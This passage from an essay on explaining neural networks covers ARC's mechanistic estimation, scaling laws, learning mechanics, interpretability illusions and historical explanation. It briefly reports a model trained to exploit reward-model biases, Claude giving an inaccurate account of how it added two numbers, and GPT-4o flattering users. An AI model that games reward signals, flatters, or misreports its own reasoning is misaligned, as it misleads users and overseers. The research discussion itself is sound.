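A guarantee of 95.3% is much easier to interpret than the loss recovered, because it holds for the real model over all inputs, with nothing removed or averaged. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading any causal-mechanistic explanation, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The method would also be a stricter test for the rival XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues found, because a proof about the whole network would have to bound what the parts outside a circuit can do.

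The weakness of compact proofs is that they must allow for small errors adding up. The attention component in these models is the product of four tables of weights. Approximating the product directly leaves a small error. When Gross and colleagues approximated each table separately and allowed for the worst way the errors could combine, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. For example, 100 errors that are each either +1 or −1 could add up to 100, but if they are independent, the size of their sum will typically be about 10. A large model has many more places for errors to enter. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up, and they suggest using the typical case instead of the worst case.

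### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that also funded the work on compact proofs, has been trying to do this with heuristic arguments since 2022. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from a model's structure, treating parts of the calculation as independent unless they are known to be connected.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions are all met, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about 3 million in total. If someone then noticed that the conditions share a cause, they would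 have to revise the estimate. A valid proof never needs this kind of revision, but the estimate might, because it gives up the worst-case guarantee that a proof provides.

ARC calls estimates of this kind mechanistic and contrasts them with sampling. Suppose a model outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, although nothing known about its structure suggests that it should output anything but 0. A sampler would conclude that the model nearly always outputs 1. ARC's ideal estimator would include those 100 outputs in its estimate but still predict 0 for every other input until it was given an explanation of why the model outputs 1. This reflects a real difference between showing that the pattern must have a reason, which the sample does, and identifying that reason, though it seems a perverse way to predict the model's outputs.

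ARC's central conjecture is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that would let an estimator do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing. The explanation would be written in a formal language for an algorithm to read, and might be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. It could therefore be mechanistic and precise but useless to someone who wants to know why a chatbot praised the soup plan. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, think mechanistic interpretability is feasible only if people can understand how networks generalise.

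A related conjecture is, roughly, that whenever a network has a property too unlikely to be a coincidence, there is a short explanation for it. To make this precise, researchers need to know what a network with no structure would do. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes certain wide random networks as this baseline because their outputs are nearly independent.

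#### Explaining 432 numbers

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how demanding this standard is. It collects tiny trained networks, the largest with 1,408 parameters, and treats an explanation of a network's performance as a mechanistic estimate of its loss or accuracy.

ARC has two ways to grade such an estimate. The first compares its error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. The second, surprise accounting, adds up how surprising the facts behind the explanation are and how surprising the network's accuracy still is given the explanation. A fact that had a 50% chance of being true counts as one bit. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

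The smallest network ARC discusses has 10 parameters and finds the smaller of two numbers, making a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. To explain it, ARC checks the signs of the parameters and the sizes of four of them (14 bits), makes four comparisons (4 bits), and confirms that two pairs of quantities are equal to within one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits). The total is 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly about as much selection as training applied.

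A network with 32 parameters is also more or less understood, but one with 432 is not. The larger network reads ten numbers and finds the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One neuron, for instance, tracks the largest number read before the most recent one. They extended this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own, and they could not use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

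Many researchers would be satisfied with an explanation that let them build a working copy of the network. By ARC's standard, that explanation is incomplete because it does not account for why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time and not 85% or 99%. Explaining a large language model to this standard would be much harder, since it has billions of parameters.

#### Beating sampling on random networks

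ARC has done better with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (networks in which every neuron in a layer feeds into every neuron in the next) with random weights. The task was to estimate each output's average over all inputs, given the weights of a particular network.

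The method starts with statistics that describe the inputs as a group, including their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes them. It doesn't run any inputs through the network. Higher-order statistics, called cumulants, describe how far the activations depart from a bell curve. Including more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computing.

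In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the versions that used the most statistics did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at rare events. About 5,700 samples are of little use for estimating the probability of an event that happens less than once in 5,700 runs. With the same amount of computing, the new method could estimate the probability of events 100 times rarer than that with an error of less than 30%.

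An average score misses cases like this, and they are why the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in the problem. A developer who could estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without seeing one could train the model to avoid it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the basic algorithm dates from 2022, and that the researchers found the details that made it work only after they set out to beat sampling. A clear numerical target can evidently help research, unlike the one that frustrated Google DeepMind's team.

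Depth is still a problem. In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for technical contests, ran a competition to estimate the average activations of random networks from their weights, using 32-layer networks in the first phase. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a summary that a contestant wrote with the help of a language model, one of ARC's own methods had beaten sampling 46-fold at a depth of 4 but only 1.3-fold at 32. Refined forms of sampling did best among the methods entrants published, but the leaders did not publish theirs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced wider networks with half as many layers, and a deadline of 17 October 2026. The new networks should suit ARC's approach better, since Wu and colleagues expect its error to shrink as the ratio of depth to width falls.

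A more basic limitation is that a random network has no learned behaviour to explain. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its good guarantees apply only to random weights. ARC accepts in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the method must handle trained networks to be of any practical use. One idea is to treat the weights as a mixture of structure and randomness, and identify the structure by following the network through training.

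### Do scaling laws explain anything?

Scaling laws describe many models at once. As Simon and colleagues summarise the evidence, the final loss of models with the same general design follows a power law in the amount of compute, the amount of data and the size of the model. For compute alone, a simple version is:

loss = *a* × compute^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from trained models. If *b* is 0.05, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by about 11%. Before training a large model, developers use laws like this to decide how to divide their computing budget.

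Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Some proposed explanations appeal to the structure of the data, such as how many dimensions it varies in, and others appeal to superposition. The design of the network and the training algorithm may also matter. Simon and colleagues think calculating the exponent in advance would be a decisive test, but no existing theory can reliably do so in realistic settings.

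Many laws of physics were discovered before anyone could explain them. Kepler found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the sun as Earth, so the law predicts that its year is about 1.88 Earth years, which is correct. Newton explained the law by gravity decades later.

Whether a scaling law is an explanation depends on what explaining requires. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that we explain a fact by deriving it from a law and the particular circumstances. By that standard, a scaling law explains a model's loss. The usual objection is that some derivations don't explain. Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, someone who knows a model's loss can use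 a scaling law to calculate how much compute its developers used, but the loss doesn't explain why they used that much.

A scaling law's equation can be solved for either loss or compute, but the explanation runs only from compute to loss, because developers can change the compute budget and the loss changes as a result. The law is therefore more than a correlation, and it can be used to estimate what a model's loss would have been with a different budget. If one model has a loss of 3.0 and another has 3.2, "It had 3.6 times as much compute" is a good explanation of the difference, provided the models are otherwise alike. This explanation is not mechanistic, and it leaves open why extra compute helps.

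A scaling law for the loss also explains only the loss, however precise it is. Two chatbots could have the same loss after their initial training and then flatter their users to very different degrees.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues want to explain laws like these. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, they argue that learning mechanics, the mathematical theory of training they hope for, is already emerging. They list seven things that they want it to be:

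- fundamental, so that it starts from the basic rules of training and eventually justifies any other assumptions
- mathematical, so that it makes unambiguous quantitative statements
- predictive, so that simple, repeatable experiments can check it
- comprehensive, so that it covers training, internal representations and final weights in one picture, though not in every detail
- intuitive, so that it makes deep learning less mysterious
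- useful, for example in choosing training settings, designing datasets and making AI safe
- humble, so that it is explicit about where it stops working.

They state the need for mathematics bluntly: "No mechanics is a qualitative science". One of their examples concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. When developers train a typical network using the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness rises and then stays close to 2 divided by the step size.

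A simple case shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose the loss depends on one weight, *w*, and equals ½ × sharpness × *w*². Its slope is then sharpness × *w*, and a step of gradient descent gives:

new *w* = *w* − (step size × sharpness × *w*) = (1 − step size × sharpness) × *w*

With a step size of 0.01, the critical sharpness is 200. At a sharpness of 150, each step multiplies *w* by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum by less each time. At 250, each step multiplies *w* by −1.5, so the weight overshoots by more each time.

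Real losses are not perfect bowls like this one. When a real network's weights begin to swing, the swings push them towards regions where the loss is less sharply curved. Theories based on this idea closely predict the path of the weights. Researchers still cannot explain quantitatively why the sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

This explanation goes further than a scaling law because it derives the number from a process we can follow step by step. That process is part of training, not a circuit in the finished network. An explanation can therefore be precise and describe how something comes about without identifying any of the network's features.

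Simon and colleagues judge that mechanistic interpretability "remains largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on mathematical principles. Some work in the field, such as Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition, is full of measurements, but most of the field's numbers measure how well an account fits one network. The field has very few laws that predict what researchers will find in the next one.

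They don't present this as a failing, because meaningful concepts are hard to express mathematically. They point out that nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why people train networks to do it. By contrast, they think learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. A theory that predicted every curve in a training run might never mention users, pride or praise. Their demand for numbers therefore applies to theories of learning, and it doesn't imply that every good explanation of a chatbot must be quantitative. They hope learning mechanics will give the assumptions of interpretability better support, for instance by showing when networks represent features as directions.

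### Replies to sceptics

Many researchers doubt that a theory of deep learning is possible, since people have been looking for one for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that the field's practical success is recent, that experiments are now plentiful and easy to run, and that researchers have joined from physics, mathematics and neuroscience. They add that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. These are reasons to keep looking, but they would hold almost as well if the search were going to fail.

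A second doubt is that existing theories cover only systems far simpler than a modern language model. Simon and colleagues' answer to this one is stronger because it relies on results. Theories of small pieces of the problem are already useful for large models. One lets developers find a good step size on a small, cheap model and use it for a much bigger one. Other researchers suggest that the field needs a theory of data. Simon and colleagues agree, and think it also needs a theory of how models learn from data.

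The last objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think human scientists are more likely to make the breakthroughs, with the help of AI, and they expect the theory to be useful in the meantime. They also argue that people will need to oversee AI systems and that a theory people can understand would help. Their prediction about who will make the breakthroughs is the weakest part of this reply. The argument about oversight would hold even if an AI system found the theory, as long as people could understand it. People might not be able to understand ARC's formal explanations.

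## When an explanation without numbers is good enough

Putting a lid on a pan of soup makes it boil sooner because less heat escapes with the steam. This explanation gives no amounts, but it shows what depends on what, and in which direction. It implies that the lid's colour would make no difference and that a lid full of holes would help less. If such a lid worked just as well, that would be evidence against the explanation. A cook who wants the soup to boil at exactly seven o'clock would need numbers.

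People who defend qualitative explanation claim that accounts like this really do explain. They don't have to claim that numbers are useless or that every plausible story is an explanation. They can also accept numerical evidence, since one way to test a claim about direction is to count how often it holds. (Supporters of learning mechanics want amounts in the theory itself, which is a stronger demand.)

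### Natural selection and the broken radio

Darwin's theory of natural selection had no equations when he published it in 1859. Individuals vary, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and individuals with helpful traits leave more offspring, so helpful traits become more common. Biderman and colleagues describe the theory as less exact than the laws of motion but still able to support reliable inferences. In 1862, Darwin studied an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He reasoned that something must pollinate it, and predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a proboscis long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found such a moth more than four decades later. Darwin got the length from the flower, and his theory supplied only the idea that the length of the moth's proboscis depends on the length of the spur.

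Biologists later added mathematics to Darwin's explanation, which let them work out things they couldn't from his version alone, such as how fast a trait spreads. If organisms reproduce by copying themselves, and those with a certain trait leave 1% more offspring, the ratio of organisms with the trait to those without it grows by 1% per generation. The trait then takes about 924 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%, compared with about 96 if the advantage is 10%. Darwin's version correctly implies that the trait will spread in both cases.

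The biologist Yuri Lazebnik thought his field needed a more formal language. *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) imagines biologists studying a broken radio the way they study cells. They buy many working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. When they remove parts one at a time, they find that the music stops without a long metal object, evidently the aerial, and name it the Most Important Component. Another laboratory finds a graphite part that some radios need instead. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which part matters.

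The biologists end up with a complete catalogue of parts, connections and the effects of removing them. They can use it to replace a burnt-out part. But if the radio is silent because several parts are badly tuned, the catalogue is little help, since tuning doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections. Lazebnik thinks an engineer could fix the radio because engineers share a standard language that includes quantities, such as the capacitance of each capacitor. Biologists instead draw arrows between proteins and write that a "balance" between proteins that promote cell death and those that prevent it "appears to control" whether cells survive.

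The comparison is uncomfortable for interpretability researchers, who also switch off components one at a time and find backups. But Lazebnik makes two complaints about biologists' language, that it is vague and that it lacks quantities, and an explanation can have one fault without the other. A circuit diagram with its values erased would still show an engineer which part amplifies the signal and what should happen if that part fails. I would call that a good qualitative explanation of how the radio works, even though nobody could use it to tune the radio.

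In the example of the two kinds of protein, the explanation has to include amounts. If one cause makes an outcome more likely and another makes it less likely, we can't predict the result from the directions alone. Suppose that signs of pride in a user make a chatbot more likely to flatter them, and that a request for honest criticism makes it less likely. A user who shows pride and asks for honest criticism could get either response, and we would have to compare the strength of the two effects to know which to expect.

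Lazebnik expected biologists to object that cells are too complex for engineers' methods. He answered that if an approach fails on a radio, it is unlikely to do better on something more complicated. He also thought that a formal description would make it obvious what biologists needed to measure.

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that researchers in a young field have to discover what there is to measure before they can measure it. Biologists had to see cells before anyone could count white blood cells. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, and measuring the listed options more precisely would not have helped. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at this stage, because researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is the right concept.

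Olah and Jermyn also warn that a single number hides most of the data behind it. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have nearly the same averages, spreads and correlation, but their graphs look completely different. Olah and Jermyn describe a similar mistake in their own team's work. A change to the team's method of extracting features looked promising on summary statistics, and the researchers realised that the statistics were misleading only when they looked at the features.

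### A rhyme, from hypothesis to intervention

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a mostly qualitative approach to study Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing how the active features influence each other and the output. They then removed the weaker connections and grouped related features by hand.

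In one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet. The first line, about a carrot, ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line that ended in "starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features influenced both the last word and an earlier one, "like". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, picking a word that fit the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the line.

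This suggested a different hypothesis. The model represents possible last words in advance, and these representations shape the whole line. Lindsey and colleagues call this planning, although the hypothesis requires only the representations and their effects. The graph could not confirm it, because it describes the imitation network. The researchers therefore intervened on the original model:

1. They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model wrote a different line, which ended naturally in "habit".
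2. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probable last word if they did it at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens.
3. They injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended the line with the injected word. A line about a peaceful night became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

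The resulting explanation contains no numbers. According to it, the ending depends on certain features at the line break and not on the same features at other tokens. The 70% success rate is evidence for the explanation but isn't part of it. The explanation doesn't predict 70% rather than 50% or 90%, and it doesn't account for the failures. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They don't know whether the model had no plan in the other half or their tools missed it.

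"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers think even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. This selection barely weakens the claim that the model *sometimes* represents a rhyme in advance, because one well-tested case is enough to establish it. It would seriously weaken a claim about how often the model does so. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot praised their soup business will also probably not get a satisfying answer this way.

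Another of their cases shows what an explanation can miss when it gives no amounts. Researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. When a user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

This answer depended partly on the features that represent the biases, since it changed to "vegetables" when Lindsey and colleagues pushed against them. But the graph showed that these features had only a weak influence. The model seemed to have a separate habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the topic was recipes, and this contributed more. The explanation "It said chocolate to please the reward model" would therefore be right about which way the biases pushed the answer but leave out the main cause. We need at least a rough comparison of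 how much each cause contributed to say which is the main one.

### Stories that fit too easily

People can be satisfied with a qualitative explanation that is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and then to explain how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph showed instead that some features estimated the size of the sum while others computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two.

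#### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that they had made a mistake of this kind. They were studying BERT, an earlier language model from Google, by finding the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and looking for what those sentences had in common. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these datasets would have led to a convincing label for the neuron.

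The team then compared three kinds of sentence sets: the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, the ten that scored highest along a random direction, and ten chosen at random. Two people looked for patterns in each set without knowing whether its sentences were random. The table gives the share of sets in which both found a pattern.

| Sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
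| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten at random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were real, but random directions produced them just as often, so they were not evidence that a neuron had a special meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction will often resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, which is why a neuron's apparent meaning changes from one dataset to the next.

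#### Maps of untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and others proposed two tests for saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that influence a network's output. In the first, the researcher maps a picture using a trained network, then replaces the network's weights with random ones and maps the picture again. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned. In the second, the researcher compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

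According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced saliency maps that did not depend on the network's weights or its training data. Olah and Jermyn point out that some saliency maps mostly reflect the structure of the picture. Such a map can still look convincing, because if the picture contains a dog, an outline of the dog's edges will look as if the network attended to the dog.

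This result doesn't apply to all saliency maps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the weights changed the maps from every method it tested that leaves the network's gradients unmodified. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome also depends on the images. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these, even guided backpropagation highlighted that object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights.

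#### Features of random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a similar check to the candidate features that sparse autoencoders find. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes and on versions of them with random weights. As a control, they replaced the representation of each input token in the trained models with fresh random noise.

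For each autoencoder, a language model described what activated each of 100 features. It then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a set of passages were the ones that activated the feature. At the largest model size, 6.9 billion parameters, descriptions of features from the model with random weights scored about as well as those from the trained model, while the control scored close to chance. The trained models had a clearer advantage at smaller sizes.

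The descriptions for random networks were true, and they were easy to get right because features from random weights tended to respond to one word or a handful of words. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract. The score could not reflect this difference. Joshi and colleagues classify such scores as evidence of association, which can show when a feature activates but not what it does in the model.

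This illusion persisted despite numerical scores, until a comparison with a network that had learned nothing exposed it.

Evidence from interventions can also be disputed. In 2023, Makelov and others warned that swapping activations along a chosen direction can itself create an illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that their technical definition of an illusion would include even intuitive, desirable explanations. It attributes the illusions in their practical examples to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its method.

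### Telling an explanation from a pleasing story

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect what they call explanatory virtues, which are qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take them from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

- The Bayesian virtues include accuracy and precision. An accurate explanation makes the observed data probable, and a precise one concentrates its predictions on a few possible outcomes.
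- The Kuhnian virtues, named after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, include consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful explanation correctly predicts things that its inventors had not yet observed.
- The Deutschian virtues, named after the physicist David Deutsch, are being falsifiable and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if people can't change its details and keep its predictions.
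- The nomological virtue is an appeal to general laws.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most when choosing between explanations. They illustrate the last of these with Deutsch's example of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth implies that winter comes everywhere at once, so it is falsifiable, and it is false. It is also easy to vary, because a different goddess with a different sorrow would explain winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half of the year. This explanation is better than the myth even without numbers, because changing the tilt or the orbit would change its predictions.

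The framework gives most of the virtues a mathematical definition. For hardness to vary, it uses the score:

score = log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this score, so that small edits make it worse. Replacing Demeter with Hera leaves the score where it was, so the myth is not on a peak. Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation ties observations together:

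co-explanation = log(probability of the observations together ÷ product of their separate probabilities)

Suppose we know that Athens is warm and Sydney is cold, but not the date. Each observation alone has a probability of about ½. If the two were unrelated, the probability of both would be ¼, but Earth's tilted axis gives the cities opposite seasons, so it is ½. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm gives one bit of co-explanation. Conspiracy theories score very well on this measure because they connect so many observations to each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think they fail mainly on simplicity.

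For most qualitative explanations, nobody could put exact probabilities into these formulas, but we can still ask rough versions of the same questions. Does the explanation make a prediction about an intervention that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong? Would the method have produced an equally good story about a random network or direction? Could we change the explanation's details and still account for the behavior equally well? Untested stories about training often do badly on all three questions.

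The question about random baselines follows from Bayesian reasoning, though it isn't a separate virtue in the framework. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, a ratio of about 0.98, so finding a pattern gives essentially no reason to think that a neuron is special.

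The table applies these criteria to the planned rhyme and to the first label for neuron 221.

| | "Features at the line break determine the rhyme" | "Neuron 221 detects questions about songs" |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the original data | Yes | Yes |
| Risky prediction | Passed: the injected word ended the line in 70% of cases | Failed: the top sentences in other datasets had nothing to do with songs |
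| Baseline | Mostly passed: the same intervention at other tokens had no effect | Failed: random directions gave patterns as often |
| Hard to vary | Yes: a different word or a different token gives a different prediction | No: "questions about meaning" or "titles in quotation marks" fits as well |
| General law | No | No |

I rated the rhyme "mostly passed" on the baseline because intervening at other tokens shows only that the location matters, which is a narrower test than comparing with random features. The test of the planned word was risky because the researchers checked what the model wrote. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the way their interventions work guaranteed that some of the effects they measured *inside* the model would match the graph, and they regard effects on the output as the most important evidence.

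Neither explanation appeals to a general law, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that this is typical of circuit explanations. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) lists some regularities researchers can rely on, such as that models forget old skills when retrained on new data. These are qualitative, but Nguyen's objection is that they hold only in closely related settings, whereas gravity both makes things fall on Earth and keeps the Moon in orbit. A law about planning could also be qualitative. It might state that a model represents a later word in advance whenever that word limits what can come before it. Researchers could test this on limericks, crossword clues and computer code without predicting any amounts.

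## Whether a model's training history can explain its behaviour

OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's flattery on changes to its training, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It did not cite a general law or say how much each change contributed. Historians explain wars and revolutions in much the same way, and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether such explanations are complete.

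### Do historical explanations need laws?

Hempel held that we explain a fact by deriving it from a law and the particular circumstances, and in 1942 he applied this view to history. He knew that historians seldom mention laws. According to *Hempel after 70 years* (2012), he thought they usually offer an "explanation sketch", with placeholders where the laws should be.

According to Dray's *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), Hempel gave two reasons for these gaps. Some laws are too familiar to be worth stating, and others are hard to state precisely in a form that fits the evidence. Dray takes an example of a familiar law from Karl Popper, who held a similar view. If we say that Poland could not prevent its division in 1772 because it faced the combined power of Russia, Prussia and Austria, we are assuming that an army never defeats a far larger one that is about equally well armed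 and led.

Few historical explanations rest on such an obvious law. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* (2021) discusses another of Dray's examples, that Louis XIV died unpopular because he pursued policies that harmed France. The law behind this explanation might be that harmful policies make rulers unpopular, but that law has exceptions. A historian could remove them by adding conditions about the wars, the taxes and the state of the country, but the law might then apply only to Louis, in which case it would do little more than repeat the explanation.

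Dray also argued that a law can be true and still fail to explain. A mechanic tells a driver that an engine seized because the oil reservoir leaked. The driver might have excellent evidence that engines always seize after such leaks, and still not understand why this one did. To understand, the driver needs to know the series of events in between. The oil ran out, so none reached the cylinder. The piston rubbed against dry walls, and the metal heated up, expanded and locked.

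A follower of Hempel could reply that a law covers each of these steps, such as the law that dry metal heats up when it rubs. Dray allows for this, but argues that these laws help to explain the seizure only as parts of the story, and that a law linking leaks directly to seizures doesn't explain it at all.

Michael Scriven thought that a law can justify an explanation without being part of it. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, illustrates this view with a car radiator that burst because someone left the car outside without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10°F (−12°C). For Scriven, this explanation is already complete, but if anyone doubts it, we can justify it by pointing out that water expands when it freezes. *Explanations and their Justifications* (1961) argues that this distinction is no basis for criticising Hempel's model. Hempel complained in *Aspects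 of Scientific Explanation* that some critics had missed his purpose, which was to analyse scientific explanation, not every use of the word "explain", such as explaining how to bake a Sachertorte.

That is a fair answer to some of the counterexamples, but it doesn't supply the missing laws. *Hempel after 70 years* argues that the social sciences have never found laws strong enough to entail a war or a revolution. It recommends that historians identify the mechanisms at work in a particular case and show how they led to the outcome.

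Unlike most histories, the training of a neural network follows exact laws. The starting weights, the data in their order, the reward signals and the rule for updating the weights determine the final weights, apart from small differences in how computers round numbers. So somebody could, in principle, complete OpenAI's sketch to Hempel's standard. The result would be a list of an enormous number of tiny changes to the weights, and most readers would understand the model's behaviour no better than before.

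People who ask why a model flatters its users want an explanation whose steps they can follow. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. Like the claim about unpopular rulers, these are rough generalisations with exceptions.

### Information about causes

David Lewis held in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash can have several causes, such as an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and each of these has earlier causes. Someone who blames the tyre doesn't have to disagree with someone who blames the driver's upbringing, because they may be interested in different parts of the history.

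On this view, no particular amount of information makes an explanation complete. Hempel compared a causal claim without its laws to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis takes this to mean that the note can help people find the treasure, but they have none of it until they do. He replies that the treasure is more like coins from a shipwreck, scattered across the seabed, each worth having even though nobody will ever find them all.

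We often want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. He also liked places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that would have been part of the history wherever he had gone. Similarly, to explain why the updated GPT-4o flattered people more than the previous version did, we have to cite something that changed. The thumbs-up signal might explain the difference, but training on text from the internet doesn't, because it is part of both histories.

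If OpenAI's account is true, it easily counts as an explanation by Lewis's standard, but that standard is low. Lewis finds a little information even in the old joke about the doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The doctor's answer at least rules out the possibility that opium is inert and the merchants secretly drug their customers. "The chatbot flatters because of how it was trained" conveys similarly little. It rules out the possibility that someone has hidden an instruction to flatter in every conversation.

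### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists have long distinguished between different kinds of cause. In 1961 Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler in New Hampshire had started to fly south on the night of 25 August. The days had grown shorter, which made the bird ready to migrate, and cold air had arrived that day. Mayr called these proximate causes. The ultimate causes are that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and that they have evolved genes that make them respond to the season.

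Two years later Niko Tinbergen listed four questions about an animal's behaviour: what brings it about now, how it develops during the animal's life, how it helps the animal survive, and how it evolved. Answers to different questions can all be true. For example, a biologist can explain a bird's song by the nerves that control it and also by the mates it attracts.

An account of a chatbot's circuits is clearly a proximate explanation. Training is harder to classify because it changes one individual step by step, as development does, but also keeps what works, as natural selection does. However, natural selection acts on a population whose members reproduce and die, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights. These comparisons can suggest what to look for in training, but they can't establish that any particular feature of a model has a purpose.

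Simpson (1963), in *Historical Science*, claimed that geologists can describe the Earth's present structure without history, but have to bring in earlier structures as soon as they try to explain it. Some AI researchers now make a similar claim about neural networks.

### The case for studying training

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra uses the title phrase for methods that examine only the finished model. She recalls that Europeans once thought a nesting bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest and thought it fed the chick as a welcome guest. After Darwin made people think about how such habits evolve, they could much more easily see the bird as a dupe.

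Saphra thinks that researchers who find a striking structure in a trained network are quick to invent a purpose for it. The structure could instead be left over from early training, as the human tailbone is left over from our ancestors' tails. It could also be a side effect that was never useful, or something the network needed only to develop a later ability.

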